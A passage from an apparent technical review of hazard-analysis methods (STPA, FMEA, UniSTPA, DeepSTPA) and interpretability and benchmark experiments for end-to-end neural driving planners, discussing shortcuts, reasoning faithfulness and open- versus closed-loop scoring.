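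These measures are sensible, but they are standard advice in reinforcement learning for almost any such network. Two of them are already part of the system, since the description of its training stage includes a store of past experiences and an exploration policy. The analysis of the layers has another problem. An unsafe control action is a command that is unsafe in a particular context, but the size of a layer's window is fixed before the car is built. The window size could well matter, since a distant cone may be only a few pixels wide. Testing this would require training the network with a smaller window and measuring whether it brakes for more obstacles, and Qi and colleagues report no such experiment.

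### UniSTPA: five stages of an end-to-end model

In UniSTPA, Kou and colleagues applied the same idea to a complete driving function, a Level 3 motorway pilot with a modular end-to-end model. They describe the work as the first systematic safety analysis of an end-to-end driving system over its whole lifecycle. They drew one control diagram for five stages, from the choice of training scenes to the car on the road, and published 14 representative unsafe control actions.

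| Stage | What it contains | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The roads, traffic and weather that the training should cover | The scenes leave out weaving traffic at slip roads; they leave out the sudden change of light at tunnels |
| Data preparation | Sensors, a detailed map and the merging of their data | There are too few data from bad weather at high speed; the map lacks temporary speed limits at roadworks; conflicts between sensors remain unresolved |
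| Closed-loop training | Modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, inside a simulated world | Perception misses small obstacles; navigation misreads instructions at complex junctions; the model predicts other cars' lane changes wrongly; training favours fast cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | An evaluator that scores paths and a validator that checks them | The validator misses conflicts in dense traffic; the evaluator scores emergency manoeuvres too highly |
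| Deployment | The car on the road | The safety limits are too lenient; an emergency manoeuvre comes too late; the car leaves its ODD without asking the driver to take over |

Two of the entries resemble the roadworks example. If the map lacked the temporary speed limits, the car would be going too fast for the closure even if it saw the cones. The entry about fast cruising concerns a wrong priority, one of the two explanations in Waymo's recall of May 2026. UniSTPA improves the analysis by including such priorities. The FMEA of the training pipeline identifies some of the same weaknesses, but UniSTPA connects each of them to a hazard on the road.

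Kou and colleagues link each of their six hazards to the losses it can cause, of which they define four.

| Hazard | Injury | Damage | Violations and disruption | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not keep the correct lane position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The car is too close to other road users | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The car follows an unreasonable path | No | No | Yes | Yes |
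| The car drives outside its ODD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The car responds wrongly to traffic signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The car does not hand over control safely when it degrades | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Surprisingly, the table does not link the unreasonable path in its third row to injury or damage, although such a path is the most direct way for a neural planner to cause harm. A path through the cones at 120 km/h can kill someone. An analyst could cover this case under lane position, but a team that ranked hazards by possible injuries would put unreasonable paths last, even though they are the planner's characteristic failure.

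### From a wrong prediction to four requirements

The paper's lane-change prediction example shows how the method derives requirements from an unsafe control action. At the roadworks, the car might plan to move into a gap in the middle lane while a van in the outer lane is about to enter the same gap. If the model does not predict the van's lane change, the two vehicles come too close. Kou and colleagues label this unsafe control action UCA-LT3 and trace it to four causes, each with its own requirement.

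| Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The training data contain too few complex lane changes | Add such scenes and vary them artificially |
| The network is too simple to pick up the early signs of a lane change | Add temporal attention, which lets the network compare moments in time |
| Delays between modules make the predictions out of date | Let the modules share internal features with little delay |
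| The training objective puts too little weight on predicting lane changes | Redesign the objective |

This is far more specific than "sufficient training", and it gives the data team, the network designers and the people who set the training objective something to work on. The causes would also produce different errors. Delayed information should produce predictions that are right but late by a similar amount each time, whereas missing data should produce errors mainly in the rare manoeuvres.

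Kou and colleagues did not look for these traces. They did not measure a model's predictions or retrain a model with a different objective, so the four causes remain informed suggestions. The requirements are also not quantified. "Little delay" could mean 10 milliseconds or 200, and if the van approaches the gap 10 metres per second faster than the car, it gains two metres on the car in 200 milliseconds.

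The third requirement conflicts with UniSTPA's approach, which depends on modules whose functions an analyst can recognise. If those modules exchange more internal features, the prediction an engineer reads in the log may explain even less of the path. The whole analysis assumes that the prediction module does the predicting, and experiments are needed to test whether modules keep such roles after joint training. UniSTPA also does not cover monolithic models, because they have no modules to put in the diagram.

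The last part of UniSTPA specifies three monitors for the car. One tracks the car's motion, a second tracks the quality of perception, and a third checks whether the planned path is reasonable. Based on the type and severity of the risk, a decision module selects one of four responses: a request for the driver to take over, reduced performance, "functional escalation" or deactivation of the system. Developers also use the monitors' findings to improve earlier stages, for instance by turning a bad path caught by the third monitor into a new test scene.

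Kou and colleagues describe this mechanism but do not test it or give the thresholds at which each response should start. The monitors also need their own analysis, because they too give commands. For instance, a takeover request issued nine seconds before the car reaches the cones may come too late for a driver who is reading.

### Ratings by the methods' own developers

Both papers contain a table in which the new method gets better ratings than plain STPA. In DeepSTPA's table, STPA identifies hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively". In UniSTPA's table, the ability to analyse learned systems is "moderate" for STPA and "strong" for UniSTPA. Each method's developers assigned these ratings themselves, and neither table includes hazard counts from an independent analysis.

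Qi and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because a diagram with more control actions will yield more unsafe ones. They took the STPA results they compare against from an earlier analysis by other researchers, in which the emergency brake consists of a sensor, a controller and an actuator. DeepSTPA's diagram shows a brake trained by reinforcement learning, so the comparison is partly between two different systems.

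Ratings of STPA itself also vary between tables. Qi and colleagues rate its cost as "low", while Kou and colleagues rate it as "high". UniSTPA's table places STPA in the later phases of development, which makes UniSTPA's coverage of the "entire lifecycle" look like a large step. But *A Review on Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis in Automated Driving* (Zhang, Lü and colleagues, 2024), to which two of UniSTPA's developers had contributed, says that engineers can use STPA at any stage, including the early concept stage.

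A better test would be to have two teams analyze the same end-to-end model, one with plain STPA and one with an extended version, and compare their lists with the failures that later occur in simulation and on the road. Shebl and colleagues did something similar when they compared hospital teams' FMEA tables with reported incidents.

### Comparisons that counted results

Researchers have compared the older methods more carefully for conventional driver assistance. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to the same collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes by itself. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen were the same, leaving eight found only by FMEA and nine only by STPA. The paper concluded that the two methods deliver similar results.

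A team that used only STPA would have found 22 hazards, and one that used both STPA and FMEA would have found 30, which does not support the common view that STPA simply replaces FMEA. However, the study covers one system, and its result depends on the skill of the few people who did the analyses. Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that FMEA identified more component faults, while STPA was better at finding the causes behind a hazard.

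The causes listed in that study also show how both methods would be limited for a neural planner. For the component that estimates the probability of a collision, the FMEA table attributes a wrong estimate to a software defect. The STPA table attributes a missing warning to several causes, including an "inadequate collision assessment algorithm". In conventional software, a programmer can investigate either cause by reading the code. If the component were a neural network, both methods would identify the network as the source of the failure but not explain what went wrong inside it.

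*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports on 21 students at the University of Stuttgart who learned fault trees, FMEA and STPA and then used them to derive safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective and fault trees the least, but STPA took the most time. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The researchers argue that finding more requirements probably matters more than speed when lives depend on the software. They also wanted to repeat the experiment with professionals, since students may benefit more than experienced engineers from a method with fixed steps.

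Zhong and colleagues report larger differences at BYD, where STPA found 67.7% more causal factors than FMEA in one application and 42.1% more than a fault tree in another. A higher count is expected because BYD's version of STPA includes a long list of prompts, such as corrosion, magnetic interference and malicious intruders. The figures do not show how many of the additional factors were important, or whether an FMEA team with the same prompts would have found them.

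Methods can also be chosen on grounds other than hazard counts. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2021) applied four methods to an automatic emergency brake and judged them with a framework from research on technology acceptance, which studies people's willingness to adopt a tool. One of the four, FRAM (the functional resonance analysis method), looks at how ordinary variations in several functions can combine into an accident. They also discuss the advantages of each method and the possibility of combining them. This is useful to a company choosing a method, but engineers' acceptance of a method does not show how many hazards they miss when using it.

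None of these comparisons involved an end-to-end model. They give developers good reason to use STPA alongside FMEA, but little information about how much either method would find in a neural planner.

### Adding risk ratings to STPA

STPA produces a list of unsafe control actions without ranking them, whereas ISO 26262 requires an ASIL for each hazardous event. BYD's solution is to carry out the HARA in the middle of STPA. Zhong and colleagues take each unsafe control action, place it in specific driving situations and rate severity, exposure and controllability. The missing steering command gets the following ratings:

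| Situation | S | E | C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway bend by day, 90–120 km/h, concrete barrier at the roadside | 3 | 4 | 1 | ASIL B |
| Bend in a town at night, 30–60 km/h, pedestrians at the roadside | 3 | 4 | 2 | ASIL C |

The unsafe control action keeps the higher rating, ASIL C. The team can then look for causes of the worst commands first, which saves work later. The rating also makes assumptions about the driver explicit. The C1 in the first row means that a driver can easily correct the error at up to 120 km/h. If nobody is supervising, C1 becomes C3, the sum rises from 8 to 10, and the same missing command requires ASIL D.

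The combined method also treats the human driver as a controller. After a switch from automated to manual driving, the driver may steer for too short a time and hit the barrier. This action gets no ASIL, because no electronic part has malfunctioned, but BYD marks it for a SOTIF analysis.

Some details of BYD's method need care before another company copies it. The table of guide words swaps the definitions of "needed but not provided" and an unnecessary command, although the worked example uses both correctly. The example also treats a steering command that comes too late the same as one that never comes. This loses information in the roadworks case, where a car that changes lanes two seconds late may clip the last few cones at an angle, while one that never changes lanes drives straight into the work area.

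### Connecting unsafe commands to road situations

Zhang and colleagues show that STPA also fits the SOTIF process of ISO 21448. A causal scenario in STPA corresponds to a functional insufficiency and its triggering condition. For example, when a lorry hides most of the cones, the unsafe control action is changing lanes too late. STPA can therefore supply scenarios to test and move some of them from area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) to area 2 (known hazardous scenarios).

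Developers usually collect scenarios first and then analyse them, so the analysis misses any scenario they did not collect. Yang and colleagues argue that a complete analysis becomes possible in theory if scenarios are instead derived by analysing how the car and its surroundings interact. But this analysis can only produce scenarios that its model of the surroundings allows. If the model includes cones but not barrels, the analysis will miss scenarios involving barrels.

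Zhang and colleagues name two weaknesses of STPA that affect all these combinations. The results depend on the team's experience, and the method has no step for checking the quality of the analysis. Their review lists attempts to add such a step through simulation, formal model checking or tests with real vehicles.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) connected the analysis to simulation. In its scenario, a car approaches a T-junction blocked by a lorry and can brake, swerve or slide sideways. The researchers used a HARA to identify hazards and STPA to identify unsafe commands, such as swerving too late. They then drew a state machine, a diagram of the stages the car can pass through from normal driving to an avoided or unavoidable collision, and used it to generate 1,880 simulated runs with different speeds, distances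 and levels of grip.

The simulations can attach a number to the words "too late". A car at speed v needs a braking distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the grip of the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by v gives the last moment at which braking alone still avoids a stationary obstacle:

t = v/(2μg).

The car at the roadworks, travelling at 33.3 m/s, must start braking at least 1.7 seconds before the cones on a dry road (μ = 1) and 5.7 seconds before them on a slippery road (μ = 0.3). Both figures exclude the system's reaction time. An analyst can therefore replace "the braking command comes too late" with a limit that depends on speed and grip and that a test team can check.

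In 1,165 of the runs, all with good grip, steering avoided the collision 81% of the time and emergency braking alone 45%. Arab and colleagues also report that their method covered all hazards and unsafe control actions, while the older approaches covered at most 75% of the hazards and 19% of the unsafe control actions. They say this coverage follows from how the method is built, since the tests come from its own list. A hazard missing from that list does not lower the percentage.

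They also claim that only the combined method could have shown how rarely the car can reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid, which happened in 1.9% of the runs. But that result came from the large number of simulations, which a team could run without either hazard analysis.

The planner in this study builds a tree of possible paths by random sampling and picks a suitable one, without using a neural network. The simulation assumes that perception has found the lorry. A team could replace this planner with an end-to-end model and keep the rest of the procedure. It would then have to consider the appearance of the scene as well as speed, distance and grip, because a network that stops for a white lorry may not stop for one with a picture of a road on its side.

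### Drafting an analysis with a language model

All these methods take a lot of expert time, and an end-to-end model changes with every retraining. In *Accelerating the Design Phase*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with supervisors from Volvo Cars, Nouri (2024) treats this as a conflict between developers' wish to release improvements quickly and the need to put every update through the safety process again. Nouri adapted STPA for development shared between several companies. To reduce engineers' involvement in the design phase, Nouri also built a prototype in which a large language model carries out a HARA. Nouri evaluated the prototype and concluded that this kind of automation could speed up the phase.

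Qi and colleagues' survey includes another early attempt, a 2023 study that used ChatGPT for STPA. Parts of the method suit a language model. Once the control diagram exists, checking every command against the four types of unsafe control action is repetitive, and a model can quickly suggest contexts that a tired team might forget, such as a worker directing traffic with a flag.

The number of hazards the draft leaves out matters more than the speed of drafting, though speed is easy to measure. A reviewer can see and delete a wrong entry, but nothing in the table shows which hazards are missing, and people who receive a long, well-written table may stop looking for more. A company could measure omissions by giving the language model a description of an older system whose failures are already known and counting how many appear in the draft. Those failures would have to be absent from the model's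 training data, or the test would measure its memory.

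## Experiments on whether a planner can be analysed part by part

UniSTPA traced a near-collision to a wrong lane-change prediction. Like any module-level analysis, this reasoning works only if the outputs an engineer can read, such as detected objects or other cars' predicted paths, determine the plan. Otherwise, a team could perfect the detection of cones and the car might still drive into a lane they close off.

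Researchers can test this by changing one thing inside a model, keeping the rest constant and measuring how far the planned path moves.

### What the planner receives

A planner built from modules cannot necessarily be analysed part by part. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes how UniAD connects its modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy prediction. UniAD's learned planner uses embeddings from these modules, not the finished object list. A final optimisation step then pushes the path away from areas the model predicts will be occupied. An engineer can therefore follow how the occupancy prediction affects the path, but tracked objects affect it mainly through embeddings. PARA-Drive, a later model, runs its modules in parallel, so it produces its object list alongside the path, as a by-product. In both models, the planner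 could respond to cones that are missing from the object list.

### Deleting one road user at a time

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) intervened on SparseDrive, a modular model with 86 million parameters. SparseDrive stores a feature vector for each road user it detects, and its planner considers the 50 detections with the highest confidence. The researchers used 81 frames from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore. For each of 4,016 detections, they set its vector to zero, reran only the planning stage and measured the relative change in the planned path.

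To judge which changes to the path were justified, the researchers gave each road user a relevance score from 0 to 1, based on its position relative to the car's corridor, the time to collision, its type and the detection confidence. Deleting a relevant road user (0.6 or more) changed the path by 0.046 on average, and deleting an irrelevant one (below 0.2) changed it by 0.005. This ratio of about 9.5 is good evidence that SparseDrive's planner mostly responds to the right objects.

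However, the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical relevant one. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner sometimes depends heavily on irrelevant objects. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this dependence, because it compares the largest of several dozen effects with an average, and the 81 frames contained only 64 relevant road users.

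The relevance score also has weaknesses. A worker standing still just outside the lane would score close to zero, although a careful driver would slow down, so the audit could count sensible caution as an error. The score also relies on the model's own detections, so if SparseDrive missed a cone, there would be no vector to delete and the audit could not assess that cone.

Guo and colleagues tested their method on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple programmed planner with deliberate shortcuts, such as braking for roadside mailboxes. When they flagged objects based solely on whether deleting them changed the path, 34% of the flags were correct, because deleting real hazards also changes the path. Adding the relevance score raised this to 95%, and the method found 89% of the planted shortcuts. An intervention therefore needs an independent account of what should influence the car, which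 a hazard analysis can supply.

### Correcting a prediction

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to UniSTPA's example by changing what a model predicts about another car. They studied one policy trained by imitation, another trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, which predicts the motion of several vehicles at once.

The two driving policies have no separate prediction output, so the researchers looked for predictions inside the network with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input. This one estimated which cell of an 8 × 8 grid another car would occupy one to four seconds later. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the planner might not use it, so the researchers also edited the information. If g is the internal vector for the other car, the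 edited vector is

g′ = g + αw,

where w is the direction the probe associates with a chosen cell, averaged over the time steps, and α sets the strength of the edit. A second probe, on a later layer, estimated the car's own planned position.

In most of the 181 cases, the researchers edited the prediction so that the other car would cross the planned path, and checked whether the plan avoided it. In 34 cases, they instead replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART, or a little over 60% each time. This shows that predictions about other cars influence these plans. Where the plan did not change, it may have been acceptable already, or the planner may have ignored the prediction.

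It is uncertain how far this result extends to end-to-end driving. The three models receive a list of objects with positions, whereas an end-to-end model has to find the objects in camera images. The researchers also measured the plan with a probe, so they did not test how the car would have driven. Each grid cell in their maps of near-collisions is 12.5 metres wide, more than three motorway lanes, so a probe like this could not distinguish a car in the closed lane from one in the lane beside it.

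The probes revealed a weakness that the final path alone would not. Before collisions, the imitation policy's internal signal for the other car became clear only in the last ten time steps (one second). The reinforcement learning policy showed a similar pattern, although it crashed too rarely for a firm conclusion. An engineer could turn this into a requirement for earlier prediction, which is more specific than "avoid collisions".

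Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 recorded scenes. The policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should be easier with no other traffic. More training data reduced the effect. The likely reason is that the training scenes nearly always contained other vehicles, so the policies had learned to use them as a guide.

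### Shortcuts through the car's own motion

A planner can also produce a plausible path without using the scene. A car that holds its lane at a steady 120 km/h travels 100 metres in three seconds. On most stretches of motorway, a human driver would end up close to the same point, so a model that only extrapolates the car's current motion gets a small error in training. At the roadworks, that model would plan a path through the cones.

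Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a 2019 paper on causal confusion by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, which gives the example of a brake indicator. The indicator lights up because the driver is braking, but a model that sees the light may learn to brake only when it is on. Extra information can therefore make a model drive worse in new conditions.

In 2023, researchers built AD-MLP, a planner with no perception. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), it used the car's state, the navigation command and the past path, and still achieved competitive scores on nuScenes. In 2024, Li and colleagues studied "ego status", the car's own speed and other motion data. According to Guo and colleagues, removing the perception input from planners left their open-loop scores almost unchanged.

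This shortcut works less well on newer benchmarks. According to *Driving on Memory*, NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed, and AD-MLP fails on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. So a planner without perception no longer scores well on these benchmarks, but a planner with cameras could still rely on its speed in the many situations where that works.

Some developers have also changed the models. PLUTO and PlanTF are trained with the car's state or the vehicle ahead hidden during part of their training. AdaptiveAD, described in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), processes the scene and the car's own motion separately before combining them. Its developers report that it relies much less on the shortcut.

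The shortcut has nevertheless reappeared in models that use language. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues trained driving models on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large dataset of real driving. One model received only text about the car's speed, past positions and route. It planned at least as well as a model that also had images and written reasoning. Giving a planner cameras and a language model therefore does not ensure that it uses them.

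Song and colleagues propose testing for such dependence by slightly changing the speed or past positions and measuring how much the planning score falls. Engineers can run this test on any model, including a monolithic one. They would have to choose the changes carefully, because stopping distance depends on speed and a good planner should respond to changes in speed.

### Can attribution predict planning errors?

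Attribution methods estimate which parts of the input an output depended on. If a car leaves the closed lane because of the cones, the image regions around the cones should matter most.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested whether such estimates can also warn of errors. They divided the images from six cameras into small regions and searched for a set S that explains the planned path ŷ. If the planner receives only S, the path should stay almost the same, and if S is missing, the path should change a lot. They combined both conditions in one score:

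F(S) = −λ₁‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖ + λ₂‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖.

Here V is the set of all regions, ŷ(S) is the path the planner produces from S alone, and the two λ values weight the conditions. The search ranks large groups of regions first, then the smaller regions within each group.

The researchers reduced each resulting map to three numbers: how evenly the planner's dependence is spread over all the pixels, how widely it is spread within each image, and how unequally it is divided among the cameras. They expected a planner that depends on one small area to be fragile. They then fitted simple statistical models to test whether the three numbers predict errors by UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD on the nuScenes validation scenes.

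The numbers had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with the path error for each planner, so they account for roughly 9% of the variation in ranks. For collisions between the planned path and recorded obstacles, the AUROC was about 0.77. This is the probability that a path with a collision gets a higher risk score than one without, and guessing would give 0.5. The number and layout of objects in the scene reached only 0.55 to 0.64. The result also held for scenes that the researchers had not used for fitting, and a weaker signal remained when they used a different attribution method.

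The researchers flagged the 10% of new scenes they predicted to be riskiest, and caught 40% to 42% of the scenes with the largest errors, about four times as many as random selection would catch. This could help a team decide which recordings to review first, but the flags missed more than half of the scenes with the largest errors, and about six in ten flags were wrong.

Yang and colleagues claim that attribution can provide useful warning signals before deployment, but they say it is not a safety certificate. They write that an AUROC of 0.77 does not mean a planner is safe, and that a planner may still use the images unreliably in a scene without a warning. Their evidence covers only three planners in open-loop tests, and they recommend separate closed-loop validation. The method is also far too slow to use in a moving car, taking about three minutes per sample for GenAD and 21 minutes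 for UniAD.

The most informative of the three numbers differed between planners. A developer would therefore have to fit the warning model separately for each planner.

The study is also relevant to the speed shortcut. The car's speed correlated with UniAD's path error at 0.399, compared with 0.061 for BridgeAD and 0.007 for GenAD. Faster driving naturally makes errors in metres larger, but that should affect all three planners. Yang and colleagues note that the pattern fits earlier criticism of planners that rely on ego status, but they do not claim to have shown that UniAD does so. Testing this would require changing the speed input and measuring the effect on the planned path.

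### Does the written reasoning steer the car?

Many vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they give a path, and this text also appears to show how they produce the path. An investigator could read "cones ahead, moving to the left lane" and take this reasoning as the cause of the lane change. Two kinds of test help check that inference. One examines whether good reasoning goes together with good driving, and the other examines whether changing the text changes the path.

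*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models with 7,285 questions about causes in nuScenes scenes. For instance, a model had to distinguish a traffic light that determines what the car does from a parked car that has no influence. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%, and four models did worse than guessing. Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions.

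The researchers then gave the models hypothetical changes to the scene, such as a green light turning red, and compared each new path with the original. The table lists the nine driving models with complete results. "Suitable change" means the path changed meaningfully in the required direction.

| Model | Path essentially unchanged | Suitable change |
|---|---|---|
| Orion | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| RecogDrive | 89.0% | 3.9% |
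| SimLingo | 80.4% | 3.4% |
| Omnidrive | 46.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenREAD | 42.9% | 10.2% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 42.0% | 20.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 34.0% | 16.8% |
| ImpromptuVLA | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| WiseAD | 17.5% | 48.7% |

These results are discouraging for steering or checking a car through text. They do not show that the models would drive through a real red light, because the cameras still showed the original scene. A car may be right to follow its cameras when the text contradicts them.

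A smaller experiment partly avoids this objection. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, Chembu and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning with five other texts, including an order to brake for a red light and instructions to turn left or right. OpenREAD's path did not change while the model had camera images, but it did once the researchers hid them. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change even when they hid both the images and the car's past motion, so reliance on the cameras cannot explain the result. However, the experiment covers only one scene, and the researchers judged the paths by eye. The result is also somewhat at odds with the table, where Alpamayo-1.5's path changed in about two-thirds of cases after a change in the question.

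During training, Alpamayo's developers rewarded the model when its reasoning text agreed with its path. Such a reward can make the two match without making one cause the other, since the model can derive both from the same images. The text and path would then pass a consistency check, but an investigator would still not know why a car changed lanes.

Song and colleagues compared models trained to write reasoning with models trained only to plan. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores little, but leaving out the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. Further reinforcement learning, intended to strengthen the reasoning, did not substantially change this. A model can therefore plan about equally well without writing reasons, but one that does write them might still use them. So they also measured attention, the weights with which a model combines earlier parts of its text.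 While writing the path, the model gave most of its attention to the motion and route data. However, a high weight is only indirect evidence that an input changed the result.

The way the researchers produced the training texts may explain part of the disconnect. They gave GPT-4.1 the scene and the path the human driver later took, and asked it to explain that path. Reviewers found almost no errors in a sample of about 5,000 explanations. But each explanation justified a decision GPT-4.1 had already been shown, so a model trained on these texts learns to write plausible justifications, whether or not it uses them to choose a path.

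### What an analyst can use

For a modular model, these experiments support testing particular links between modules. Waymo's recall report did not establish whether its software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given them too little priority. In a model like SparseDrive, an engineer could insert the features of correctly detected cones and run the planning stage again. If the path now left the closed lane, poor recognition would explain the failure, but if it still ran through the cones, the fault would lie in how the planner uses them. Guo and colleagues already have a method that deletes features instead of inserting them, but they did not test it on lane closures.

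The logged object list is weaker evidence because these experiments changed internal features, not the finished list. The causes that UniSTPA assigns to separate modules are therefore hypotheses that a developer can confirm or reject for a particular version of the model. The results give less support to DeepSTPA's analysis of individual layers, since none of the experiments connects a layer's size or type to a hazard.

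The most practical tests for a monolithic model change its inputs. An engineer can blank out the cones, alter the speed reading or remove the cars ahead, and see whether the planned path changes. Attribution automates part of this search and does not need named modules. But it cannot distinguish between the two explanations in Waymo's recall report, because the path would not depend on the cone pixels whether the planner failed to recognise the cones or recognised them but gave them no weight.

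Probes might eventually distinguish the two by showing whether the network contains information about the closure. Jeon and colleagues found such information in policies without a prediction module, but each car had its own place in the input. In a network that receives only pixels, an analyst would first have to find where it represents the cones, and then show that editing this representation changes the path. Written reasoning can suggest what to look for. If a model writes that it is following the car ahead, an engineer can remove that car from the simulation and run the scene again.

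## Experiments on whether dangerous situations can be found before release

Rerunning a scene without the car ahead tests one suspicion about a planner. Before release, developers have to test every suspicion in the hazard analysis and look for hazardous situations nobody suspected, which ISO 21448 places in area 3. They do most of this work in simulation, so its value depends on whether a planner that would fail on the road also fails in simulation.

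### From a triggering condition to a pass rate

Scenario-based testing turns the entries in a hazard analysis into test drives. For the hazard of a lorry hiding traffic cones, engineers choose the quantities that could matter and a few values for each. Three speeds, four distances at which the cones come into view, three kinds of marker, and day or night give 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 scenarios. Each scenario needs a pass criterion, such as the car leaving the lane or stopping before the first cone. Patel and colleagues describe a method that combines such values systematically, but it relies on experts to choose the quantities.

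The pass rate is the share of scenarios the car handles safely, and coverage is the share of listed combinations that engineers have tested. A car that is tested on all 72 combinations and passes 69 has a pass rate of 96% and a coverage of 100%. Neither number is the probability of a crash at a real closure, because the three failures could all involve barrels at night, which may be rare in one country and common in another.

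Engineers can better estimate the probability of failure by drawing scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur on the road. If the car passes 300 such scenarios in a row, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. A car with a failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The conclusion applies only to closures that the scenario generator can produce.

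### Why open-loop error can mislead

Suppose a car is driving in the open lane beside the roadworks, 0.9 metres from the cones. Every second, the planner's path ends 5 centimetres too close to the cones. In an open-loop test, each new plan starts from the human driver's recorded position in the middle of the lane, so the error is always 5 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, each plan starts where the last one left the car.

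What happens next depends on how the planner reacts to being off-centre. One planner has rarely seen the road from there, and its offset e grows by 30% every second on top of the new error:

eₙ₊₁ = 1.3eₙ + 0.05.

The offset is 0.45 metres after five seconds and 1.19 metres after eight, so the car has hit the cones. Another planner corrects half of its offset every second:

eₙ₊₁ = 0.5eₙ + 0.05.

Its offset never exceeds 10 centimetres. The open-loop error is 5 centimetres for both, because the test never puts either car off-centre.

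Some evidence suggests that this compounding matters in practice. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced a widely used benchmark, compared open-loop scores with closed-loop drives of different lengths. The scores agreed better when the drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as expected if errors build up over time. Letting the other vehicles react to the car made little difference.

Open-loop tests can also penalise good driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that these tests often count valid alternatives, such as a slightly later lane change, as errors.

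*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best open-loop planner in a 2023 competition on the nuPlan dataset drove poorly in closed loop. The paper also compares seven planners, most of them older. UniAD had the smallest average distance from the human path, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst closed-loop score. The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and closed-loop score, where −1 would mean that smaller distances always go with better driving. The seven results in its table give only about −0.14, which strengthens its conclusion that distance from the human path is a poor guide to closed-loop driving.

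### How current benchmarks score a planner

Newer benchmarks replace that distance with checks on what the path would lead to. In NAVSIM's first version, the planner receives recorded images and produces one four-second path. A simple simulation follows the path while the other traffic moves as recorded. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12,

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Each runs from 0 to 1, and benchmarks report the result out of 100. A collision can therefore reduce the score for a scene to zero, however good the rest of the path is.

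The best planners now score higher than the recorded human drivers, who get 94.8 according to *EponaX* (2026). *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.6 for its planner, DriveSTA-Scale, which learns from both the human path and high-scoring variations of it.

The planner has a higher total score than the human drivers because it makes more progress, not because it drives more safely. The human drivers have a perfect collision score and the planner has 99.3, which corresponds to at-fault collisions in roughly 85 or more of the 12,146 test scenes. Those scenes last only 13.5 hours in total. A team that looked only at the total score would miss this and conclude that the planner drives better than a human. The collisions do not give a crash rate for the road, however, since the benchmark leaves out easy scenes and the other traffic cannot make way.

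NAVSIM's second version adds a test of recovery called pseudo-simulation (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*). Before the test, software reconstructs each recorded scene in three dimensions and renders images from positions up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path. The planner plans first from the real images and then from each rendered position. The score for the second stage gives most weight to the rendered positions nearest the end of the planner's first path, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. The test would expose the planner in the example whose offset keeps growing. On the hard version of the test, the best result in Rao and colleagues' comparison is 57.1.

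In Bench2Drive, the planner drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where its actions change what it sees next. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route still scores 60. The success rate counts only routes completed in time and without a violation.

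Driving scores have risen quickly, from 45.8 for UniAD and 42.4 for VAD, another planner from 2023, to an average of 96.5 over three training runs in *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In the one run with detailed results, the *MOVER* planner completed 198 routes successfully and failed 22. If every successful route scored 100, the failed routes lost about 34 points each on average, between the penalties for running a red light and for hitting a vehicle. The planner also scored only 50% in scenarios that require giving way. Li and colleagues do not claim a safety gain, because their improvement over the planner they started from is within the variation between runs.

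| Test | How it works | Recent leading result |
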